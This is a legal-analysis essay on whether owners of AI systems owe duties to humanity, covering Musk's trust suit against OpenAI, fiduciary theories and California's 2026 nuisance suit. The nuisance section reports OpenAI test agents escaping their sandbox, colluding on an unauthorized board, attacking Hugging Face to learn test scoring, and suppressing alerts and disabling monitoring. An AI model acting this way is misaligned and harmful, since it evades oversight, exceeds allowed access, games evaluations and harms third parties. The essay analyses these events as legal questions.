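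Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on this history when she let Musk's case proceed on 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through his special interest in the trust's purpose. OpenAI objected that he had given through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds, and could not complain about the use of money he no longer owned. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes a tax deduction at once, gives up ownership of the money and then recommends where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the objection because Musk had recommended the gifts and the funds had followed his advice. She wrote that the opposite rule would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

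Even so, donors have limited rights. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's derivative claims, in which he sued on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit to recover the nonprofit's losses. A donor can enforce the terms of a gift without having the right to sue on the charity's behalf. OpenAI (2026) also pointed out in a court filing that, under California law, only another director, a minimum number of the charity's members or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a charity's director.

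Someone who has not donated to OpenAI has a much weaker legal position than a donor like Musk, even if an OpenAI model might endanger them. They can write to the attorney general, who in California may authorize a private person to sue under the state's supervision, but they cannot insist on that authorization.

### From a donation to a trial

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He paid $5 million a quarter at first, and $12.7 million of the total covered OpenAI's office rent. The parties agreed on these facts but disagreed about whether the money came with conditions.

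A gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust. The charity must use the money for its mission but owes the donor nothing more specific. A gift for a particular purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, can create a trust. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would share its technology publicly. OpenAI replied that these were just features of the organization he had chosen to support. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's condition may overlap with a charity's existing mission, and left for trial whether Musk had imposed any conditions.

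The judge had already expressed doubt in 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial and called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Musk's best evidence concerned whether his co-founders had been honest with him. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless they committed themselves to the nonprofit, and they assured him that they supported it. That November one of them, Greg Brockman, wrote in his private notes that if they adopted a for-profit structure three months later, "then it was a lie". But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", which makes it harder to believe that everyone had understood his gifts as conditional on OpenAI staying noncommercial.

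In 2019 OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees there, along with substantially all the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. If there was a trust, 2019 is a plausible date for the breach, five years before Musk sued.

### What Musk asked for

News reports give different figures for the money at stake. Goldman (2026) puts the claim at $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, while Local News Matters puts it at $134 billion in *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk also changed his demands shortly before the trial, and the court papers show those changes better than a single figure.

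In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's filing. His expert multiplied the for-profit company's current value by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions. Under this theory, the nonprofit had made all the wrongful gains and would hand them to Musk. The expert accepted in his deposition that some of the nonprofit's economic interests would transfer to Musk. A lawsuit about a trust for humanity would thus have moved money from the charity to a donor who owned a rival company.

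On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any claim to money for himself and named no sum. He asked the court to:

- hold OpenAI permanently to "safety-first AI development", open research and the broad benefit of humanity;
- remove Sam Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman from their posts in the company;
- make both men give the charity their shares and other personal gains;
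- return to the charity everything that others, including Microsoft, had gained at its expense;
- undo the restructuring of October 2025.

OpenAI answered that Musk now had no standing, since a claim to recover money for the nonprofit is a derivative claim and the judge had already dismissed those. Musk therefore risked having no right to sue if he sought money on the charity's behalf, but seeking it for himself made him look like a competitor trying to take a charity's money. He could respond by pointing to the California statute he relied on, which lets a person with standing seek an order to "correct" or "otherwise remedy" the breach of a charitable trust. The verdict made it unnecessary to resolve this dispute.

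The first remedy would have come closest to an ownership duty. The court would have kept the power to punish disobedience in any future product release, fundraising or corporate deal that touched on the founding commitments. OpenAI objected that a judge could not police its business decisions indefinitely and that the order would displace the two attorneys general. The objection has force, because a judge could not apply "safety-first" to a particular model without first writing the rules that a regulator would normally write.

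### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The judge had put a few of Musk's 26 original claims on a fast track. Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped with the breach.

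The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims as filed too late. Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust, so he needed a breach that he neither discovered nor should have discovered before August 2021. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed to the creation of the subsidiary in 2019, and the jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI.

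The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own the same day, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She confirmed this in a written order two days later.

The verdict form required the jurors to stop once they found that the claims were too late. The court therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, what its terms were, whether OpenAI had breached them or whether Microsoft had helped. It also did not decide whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was "substantive", which is fair of the finding on Musk's delay. He went too far in saying that the jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", because they ruled only on timing. The verdict also does not support Musk's statement that Altman and Brockman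 undoubtedly stole a charity and that only the date is in question.

The trial also barely addressed harm to humanity. Gonzalez Rogers did not let the witness Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, tell jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them. This was reasonable in a dispute over a donor's conditions, since neither condition Musk described in his deposition concerned safety.

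The time limit for suing would be a problem for any duty of this kind, because it runs from when a particular plaintiff knew or should have known of the wrong. There is such a date for a donor but not for humanity. If a company departs from its mission in small steps over eight years, there may never be an obvious time for anyone to sue.

Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Normally he cannot do so until the whole case has ended, and several of his competition claims remain. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case whose latest entry is for 10 August 2026, reports that she had not yet granted one and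 that he had not filed a notice of appeal. No later step is known. The judge has also sent the parties to mediation, so a settlement could end the case before any appeal. An appeal will be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

### Does power over people create a duty to them?

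Musk's claim depended on a gift and a promise. Most owners of AI systems have received no donations and published no charter, so a fiduciary duty to humanity would need another source.

Ordinary fiduciary law doesn't make an AI laboratory a fiduciary for humanity. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine 2023) uses legal scholar Tamar Frankel's test, which finds four elements in every fiduciary relationship. The fiduciary offers a socially desirable service that usually takes expertise, the other party entrusts it with property or power, this exposes that party to risk, and monitoring the fiduciary would cost too much. An AI laboratory arguably meets three of these conditions in relation to humanity, but it fails the second because humanity never entrusted it with anything.

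Two works on international law try to avoid that step, at least for states. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that a fiduciary relationship can arise wherever one party holds discretionary power over the important interests of people who are vulnerable to it. Parents are an example, since no child agreed to be under their authority. A state holds such power over everyone subject to it, and on this view it may use that power only on their behalf. They derive human rights from this relationship.

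Eyal Benvenisti's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) compares states to the owners of small apartments in one crowded building. A government that dams a river or hoards a vaccine affects foreigners who had no vote on it. Benvenisti argues that because each state controls part of the world's resources and excludes everyone else from them, it has a duty to hear foreigners and weigh their interests. It should accommodate those interests at least where it loses nothing by doing so, but it may still put its own citizens first.

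Neither argument transfers easily to a private owner. Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory is about what could justify the authority a state claims to tell people what to do. A laboratory can decide alone to release a model that raises the risk of an engineered epidemic in countries where it has no customers, but it claims no such authority. It imposes a risk, much as a chemical plant does, and the law usually requires a chemical plant's owner to be careful but doesn't require the owner to run it for the neighbours' benefit. The theory would fit better if an AI company came to govern people in practice, for example by setting the terms on which a public administration made its decisions.

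Benvenisti's argument gets closer, since part of it is already about ownership and exclusion. An AI company trains its model on what millions of other people have written, which weakens any reply that it built the model, whereas no state made its territory. Even so, a duty to listen to outsiders would not stop an owner from going ahead after listening.

Both theories support a legislature that wants to impose a duty on owners more than they support a judge looking for one in existing law. If states are trustees for humanity, they presumably ought to control private owners who endanger people at home or abroad.

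### Duties to users

A narrower proposal has attracted more attention from lawyers. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain suggested more than a decade ago that digital platforms are "information fiduciaries", which owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors do their patients. For instance, a map company should not accept payment from a restaurant to send drivers past it. Balkin accepted that this duty would not protect people who aren't users, and he proposed a separate idea, "algorithmic nuisance", for them.

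Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposed duty to users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and exploiting their data, its directors cannot also be loyal to those users. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, and that a duty to users would be one more law to obey.

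His answer works for definite prohibitions, such as a ban on selling what users confess to a chatbot. It works less well for loyalty in the full sense, which would affect nearly every decision about a product's design. OpenAI has avoided the conflict in safety and security decisions by requiring its directors to consider only the mission, but it took two attorneys general to obtain that rule.

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), William Marks agrees that the original proposal failed but gives a different reason. He argues that platforms have no defined purpose and that their users neither delegate much to them nor depend on them in the trusting way that fiduciary law requires. AI systems often have these features, because companies sell them as advisers, therapists and companions. Marks would have courts decide whether a duty exists by looking at how a company markets and designs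 a system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how people rely on it. The duty would fall on the deployer, who could not disclaim it in the terms of service. A company would breach this duty if its therapy chatbot recommended a clinic in return for a commission. Marks thinks courts could apply this approach now, without new legislation.

This seems the most workable of the fiduciary theories, mainly because it gives the claim to an identifiable person. But that also means it does little for humanity. If a chatbot helps its user make a weapon, the company owed loyalty to the user, not to the victims. Boine wants AI systems to serve society's interests as well as the user's, and counts people as beneficiaries even if they do not know a system is being used on them. That extension brings back the difficulty of serving people who want different things.

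### When beneficiaries want opposite things

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that is very good at biology. It could help doctors treat a fatal disease, and it could help a terrorist design a virus. The laboratory can publish the weights, give access only to approved hospitals, or withhold the model entirely. The figures below are invented and assume that the virus would kill 10 million people.

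| Option | Patients saved per year | Added yearly chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths per year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 |
| Approved hospitals only | 8,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Loyalty to humanity settles some questions here. The directors must ignore the revenue from selling access, and a director who owns shares in a company that makes a competing drug should not vote. The directors must also act in good faith, so they cannot choose an answer first and find reasons for it later. The related duty of care requires them to investigate the 0.1% carefully instead of guessing.

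Trust law also requires a trustee to be impartial between beneficiaries whose interests conflict. A trustee who holds a fund for a widow during her life, and for the children after her death, may not invest everything for high income now and leave the children a depleted fund. Similarly, the laboratory may not ignore the 2,000 patients whom restricted access would leave untreated, many of them perhaps in countries without an approved hospital. But impartiality only requires giving each group due regard, which doesn't determine how much each should get. In a family trust, the trust document usually deals with that, or the adult beneficiaries can agree to a compromise, but humanity has no such document and cannot consent.

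On these figures, restricted access looks clearly best, but the result depends on the risk estimate. If restricting access always cuts the risk by nine-tenths, publishing saves more lives whenever the yearly chance of disaster it adds is below about 0.02%, a fifth of the figure in the table. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of five about an event that has never happened. Some people would also refuse any gamble with 10 million lives, whatever the average outcome, and others would give extra weight to patients who are certain to die. Two loyal boards could therefore reach opposite decisions, and a court would normally uphold both if the directors were honest, informed and within the bounds of reason.

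A duty not to *harm* humanity would give a clearer answer, because the law generally treats causing deaths differently from failing to prevent them. The owner could almost always lawfully withhold the model, but might break the law by publishing it. This duty is easier to enforce than a duty of loyalty, but the patients, who are also part of humanity, would lose out under it.

By contrast, the open-source promise that Musk alleged would, taken literally, have required the laboratory to publish the weights. Anyone could check whether it had kept that promise, but judging by the figures in the table, keeping it would be a mistake.

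## California's 2026 suit against OpenAI: dangerous AI as a public nuisance

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that the company tested dangerous AI models so carelessly that the testing became a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Bonta had agreed a year earlier not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, but his nuisance claim does not depend on that agreement or on any donor, charter or contract. A factory owner who pollutes a river is liable to the town downstream even if he never promised to keep the water clean. Nuisance law already gives owners this duty toward strangers, and Bonta wants a court to apply it to AI.

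Reuters, in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Florida's attorney general had already included a public nuisance claim in a 1 June suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over the risks of a different product, ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

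### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. City & State PA (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, escaped and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

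OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has written of "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times. California's lawyers use the same counts of agents and add that the agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report.

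OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). OpenAI has also admitted that it was not monitoring its agents in ways its researchers considered important, NPR reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

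The known harm was small for an attack of this size. Two weeks afterwards, Porcaro called the reported loss of data "fairly benign", since the agents had taken the answers to a test of hacking skills. But OpenAI had just disclosed that the agents had also breached several other public services, and more incidents have come to light since. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents have also got into foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. It also alleges that, in a separate incident, a swarm of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. There are no reports of physical injury from any of these incidents.

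It is less clear what warning OpenAI had. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs would be much worse than missing them, and Bonta has not yet had to prove either.

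### What the state claims and what it wants

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, relies on two laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it neglected the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework calls for. The second law is the part of California's Civil Code that lets public officials have a nuisance abated (removed or made harmless).

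The deception claim is more conventional than the nuisance claim and probably easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's published assurances with what its staff did. But it wouldn't cover a company that ran dangerous tests without giving any assurances. The nuisance claim would still cover that company, so it matters more for an ownership duty.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His public statement calls these "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent briefly straying outside its instructions might count as an incident. The figure is still higher than any that OpenAI has published or outside researchers have found, according to NPR. The state blames OpenAI for the lack of detail, saying the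 company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

The state also casts doubt on OpenAI's September pause in training, which the company described as a real competitive disadvantage. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it six days later, on 1 October.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, abate the nuisance, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting each of the 17,600 hostile actions would bring the total to $88 million. The way judges count violations can therefore matter more than the penalty for each one.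 In 2022 a California appeal court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual pieces of misleading marketing for surgical mesh.

NPR reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. Penalties and surrendered profits would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, which the state refers to together as "OpenAI". But the Foundation did not run the tests. To hold it liable as a controller, Bonta will probably need to show what its directors or safety committee did, or failed to do, about the tests.

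### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, complained to NPR that the state was singling out his company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He is right that the problem is common, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar breaches, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed their own suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and cite press coverage that attributes the report to an Anthropic model.

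The point is weak as a legal defence, because an owner can't excuse one nuisance by pointing to others. It is stronger as a complaint about fairness, because an order against OpenAI alone would burden one competitor and not the others. But Bonta may also pursue other companies. He said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

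According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri also said that since July the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the attack, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Bonta's lawyers now cite one of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, an October report that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that fears such lawsuits may publish less, although doing so would make it hard for OpenAI to defend itself against a charge of secrecy.

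No court has ruled on these allegations yet, and no filing by OpenAI in response is known. The latest news of the case is Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, about a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations.

### What California must prove

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property, so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects an entire community or neighbourhood, or "any considerable number of persons", at the same time, even if it affects some more than others.

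A public nuisance must interfere with **a right common to the public**, and harming many people does not always do that. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives the example of a polluted stream. Pollution that only deprives a hundred landowners of water violates a hundred private rights, but if it also kills the fish that anyone may catch, it interferes with a right of the public.

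Hugging Face's servers are private property, so OpenAI could argue that its agents violated the rights of only one company, or a few dozen. The state therefore defines the interest at stake much more broadly, as everyone's use of computers and the internet, and describes any product or service that relies on either as potentially at risk. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organizations and services, a narrower allegation that fits the wording of the Code better.

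To be a public nuisance in California, an interference must be **substantial and unreasonable**. The state's Supreme Court set out this test in 1997 in People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna, a case about gangs in a San Jose neighbourhood. Interference is substantial if an ordinary person would consider the harm significant. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct.

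The state argues, according to IBTimes UK, that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. That comparison clearly favors the state, because unsafe testing has little value that safe testing lacks. OpenAI will presumably want the court to weigh the testing as a whole, since a developer has good reason to find out what a model can do without its usual safeguards before a criminal does. But removing the safeguards makes it more important that the test environment contains the model, and OpenAI would still have to explain why nobody was watching the environment closely enough.

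**Causation** requires that the defendant's conduct be a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. This should be one of the easier elements for the state to prove, at least for attacks that OpenAI has acknowledged, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models in its own tests, with no customer or criminal in between. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do, but the state already calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

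A Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes OpenAI as having "released" the model. OpenAI had not released it, and this affects which laws apply. Product liability generally covers products that a company has put on the market, whereas nuisance can cover a model that no customer has used, as long as its owner's activities interfere with the public.

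**Abatement.** A judge who finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it or to pay for ending it. The order can forbid otherwise lawful conduct. In Acuna, the court upheld an injunction that barred alleged gang members from appearing together in public within a four-block area. A court could similarly bar OpenAI from running certain tests until it had better containment, even though no statute forbids them. The order would have to be specific, but Bonta's request that OpenAI develop its models "safely" is as vague as the "safety-first" order Elon Musk wanted.

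Two other rules make nuisance attractive for protecting the public. California's Civil Code provides that no lapse of time can legalize a public nuisance that actually obstructs a public right, so Bonta's claim is less likely to fail because of delay, as Musk's did. Bonta also doesn't have to show that he suffered a loss himself, whereas a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is specially injurious to that person. This limit on private suits may explain why the title of the four nonprofits' complaint mentions only the Unfair Competition Law, although a private plaintiff under that law must also have lost money or property.

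The plaintiff in Bonta's case is the people of California, so a court would be protecting them. Australians, whose government's websites OpenAI's agents reached, would benefit only if the suit led OpenAI to run safer tests.

### Danger before injury

At his press conference, Bonta warned that without proper safeguards these models endanger "anything connected to the internet", including power grids and hospitals. Much of the case rests on the risk of such harm, because nobody alleges that OpenAI's agents have shut down a power grid.

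The law has long treated some risks as nuisances in themselves. The Restatement's examples of interference with public safety include storing explosives in the middle of a city. A plaintiff can sue before anything explodes, because people living nearby are already in danger.

California's courts have been stricter about claims based on fear alone. In 1994 an appeal court rejected a claim by property owners near an airport in Orange County who feared that its fuel tanks might explode. The court held that fear of a future accident did not amount to a private nuisance. The owners could not sue over a public nuisance either, because they faced the same kind of danger as everyone else in the area. The second reason does not apply to an attorney general, who may sue on behalf of everyone, but the first remains relevant.

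Bonta's case rests on more than fear, because the agents broke into other people's systems in more than one incident. The state also says that the public should not have to "take steps and bear the cost" of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments. If hospitals and water utilities can show that they have already spent money on such protection, the state can point to a present injury, though it will be hard to separate that spending from what they would have spent against ordinary hackers.

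California would have a much harder case if OpenAI had trained an equally dangerous model and contained it properly. A judge would then have only experts' estimates of what might happen, like the invented figures for the biology model in the previous section. Nuisance law seems suited to an owner whose system has already escaped at least once, but it is much less reliable against a catastrophic first escape.

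### Lead paint and opioids

Governments have often tried to use public nuisance law against whole industries. A California lead paint case shows how far a court may go in the government's favour.

Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead pigment in 2000, and nine other cities and counties later joined it. They argued that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. In 2014 a trial judge ordered three companies, ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2017 but limited it to homes built before 1951, because there was too little evidence that the companies' promotion had caused lead paint to be used in newer homes. The trial court then reduced the fund to $409 million. In 2019 the companies settled for $305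 million.

The companies had objected that paint inside a private house could not interfere with a public right. The appeal court answered that housing is an essential community resource, much like water or electricity, and that the public has an interest in homes that do not poison children. Bonta could make a similar argument about the internet. The court also distinguished the fund from damages. The fund was meant to remove a hazard before it hurt more children, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that every house had already harmed someone.

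But the case took 19 years. OpenAI could replace its models dozens of times in that period, so a final judgment about how it tested GPT-5.6 Sol would be mainly of historical interest. A judge could order precautions much sooner through a preliminary injunction if Bonta asked for one and showed that he was likely to win.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in an opioid case. In 2019 a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards addressing the state's addiction crisis, ruling that its misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that the state's complaint concerned a product that had hurt individuals, and that there is no public right to be free from such products. It also found that Johnson & Johnson gave up control of its pills when it sold them, so it could not prevent their misuse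 or end the nuisance. The court refused to extend nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of lawful products, and left that policy decision to the legislature.

Oklahoma's decision does not bind California, and it would not help OpenAI much here. OpenAI had sold nothing to the agents' victims. It controlled the models, or should have, and could have switched them off. Bonta's case resembles the old nuisance cases over smoke and pigsties more closely than the lead-paint case did, because the harm came directly from something the owner was operating.

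The Oklahoma court's reasoning would be far more useful to a company that had published a model's weights. If a stranger used a copy to attack a hospital, the company could argue, as Johnson & Johnson did, that it no longer controlled the product that caused the harm. A California court might still hold the company liable, since the paint companies were held liable even though they had lost control of their paint decades before the trial. But the paint companies had promoted the dangerous use of their product, while an AI company would normally have prohibited using its model for such an attack.

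### Regulation by lawsuit

Critics of these cases object that almost anything harmful can be called a nuisance. In 1993 a federal appeal court refused to let a North Dakota school district sue a manufacturer of asbestos plaster for nuisance. It warned that nuisance law would otherwise become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". If a judge can balance the harms of an entire industry against its benefits, companies cannot know the rules until they have broken them. The judge also hears only from the parties to the case, has no technical staff, and may reach a different conclusion from a judge in the next state.

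Part of this criticism applies to Bonta's suit. He wants a court to decide how OpenAI should test its most advanced models. Experts disagree on that question, and it will change with every new model. A regulator could at least revise its rules without waiting for another lawsuit.

Defenders of nuisance law reply that legislatures seldom foresee new dangers, so someone has to be able to stop those dangers until a legislature can take over. Under California's Civil Code, nothing done under the express authority of a statute counts as a nuisance. A comparable principle applies to claims under federal common law. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected such a nuisance claim, brought by several states against power companies over greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating them. An AI company that dislikes being regulated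 through lawsuits therefore has a reason to support legislation.

The objection that the rules are unclear is also weaker for OpenAI than for most defendants. OpenAI can hardly say that it had no idea what precautions were reasonable, because it had written down how it would contain and monitor dangerous models. The state alleges that it did not do so. But using a company's own policies against it may lead competitors to promise less. A California statute that penalizes large developers for breaking their safety frameworks creates a similar temptation, but it at least requires them to have a framework.

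Porcaro would instead treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite. He argues that some of its risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful the owner is, so the owner should pay for the harm without proof of carelessness. That would help a victim like Hugging Face more than Bonta's suit does. But unlike an order to abate a nuisance, it would mainly determine who pays after the harm occurs.

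### Algorithmic nuisance

Jack Balkin proposed "algorithmic nuisance", a way to protect people who are not a company's users, a decade before Bonta's suit. Under his proposal, businesses may not use their advantages in information, monitoring and computing power to shift the harms of their activities onto the general public. He compared these harms to pollution without enough benefit to society to justify it. For example, an employer might save money by letting software reject job applicants, while those wrongly rejected lose a chance at work.

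California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office applies much the same principle. In a central paragraph of its complaint, it objects that people and organizations who rely on the internet are having to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' experiments. OpenAI, meanwhile, gets the benefit of testing quickly.

Balkin and Bonta also both hold people responsible rather than the machine. Balkin warned against the homunculus fallacy, the belief that an algorithm contains a little person with good or bad intentions. He thought the laws of robotics should be addressed to the people and organizations that use robots. Bonta similarly dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames decisions by OpenAI's management. That makes legal sense, since a court can give orders only to OpenAI, but it slightly overstates management's role in what happened. The 700 agents coordinated an attack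 that none of their developers had asked for, and better management may not be enough to prevent the next one.

Balkin was mostly concerned with systems that work as intended and do damage through thousands of ordinary decisions, while California is suing over a failure of containment. His version of nuisance also has no fixed legal elements. He offered it as a principle for making policy, from which duties of transparency, due process and accountability would follow. Bonta has to satisfy the Civil Code, which does not cover transparency. He has to rely on subpoenas to find out what happened in the other incidents, and he says OpenAI has not properly answered them.

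## The public trust doctrine: Chicago's harbour, Mono Lake and the case for extending it to AI

The public trust doctrine is a rule of property law for resources that the whole public depends on, chiefly navigable waters and the land beneath them. The state holds these resources for the public and may not give up control of them. A company can acquire rights in them, for example to build a pier or draw off water, but those rights stay subject to the public's, so the company never had a secure right to harm the resource. This gives the public a stronger starting position than nuisance law does, under which California has to prove that OpenAI interfered unreasonably with a public right.

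The public trust doctrine goes back to the Roman emperor Justinian's *Institutes*, which list air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to all. In English law the Crown became trustee of the tidal waters, and the American states later took over that role. The doctrine has little in common with the charitable trust that Elon Musk alleged, since it needs no donor or deed.

### Chicago's harbour

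In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, nearly all of Chicago's waterfront. Four years later it repealed the grant. The railroad argued that the land was now its property. In 1892 the US Supreme Court sided with the state by four votes to three.

Justice Stephen Field, writing for the majority, accepted that Illinois had owned the lake bed, but held that the state had owned it in trust so that people could sail, trade and fish on the water above without interference from private parties. The legislature could sell parcels for wharves and docks, which help people use a harbour, or parcels whose loss would do the public no harm. It could not sell the entire harbour, because no later legislature could then protect the public's interest in it. In the words of U.S. Reports, the official record of the court's decisions,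 giving away the harbour bed "was not competent for the legislature". Field allowed that the state might owe the railroad something for improvements it had built.

Field is better known as a champion of business against regulation, but Aziz Huq (2022) explains in *The Public Trust in Data* that Field also detested special privileges for corporations. It is still unclear whether the railroad had bribed legislators. Huq cites the legal scholars Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, who found that the records probably suggest bribery but do not prove it.

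Three justices dissented in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois*. Justice Shiras wrote that he had supposed it "well settled" that a state could sell land under navigable water as freely as its other land. Critics still make the objection behind his dissent, that judges should not stop elected representatives from selling what belongs to the state. Huq replies that democracies routinely limit what elected leaders may do, for instance with the police or the running of elections.

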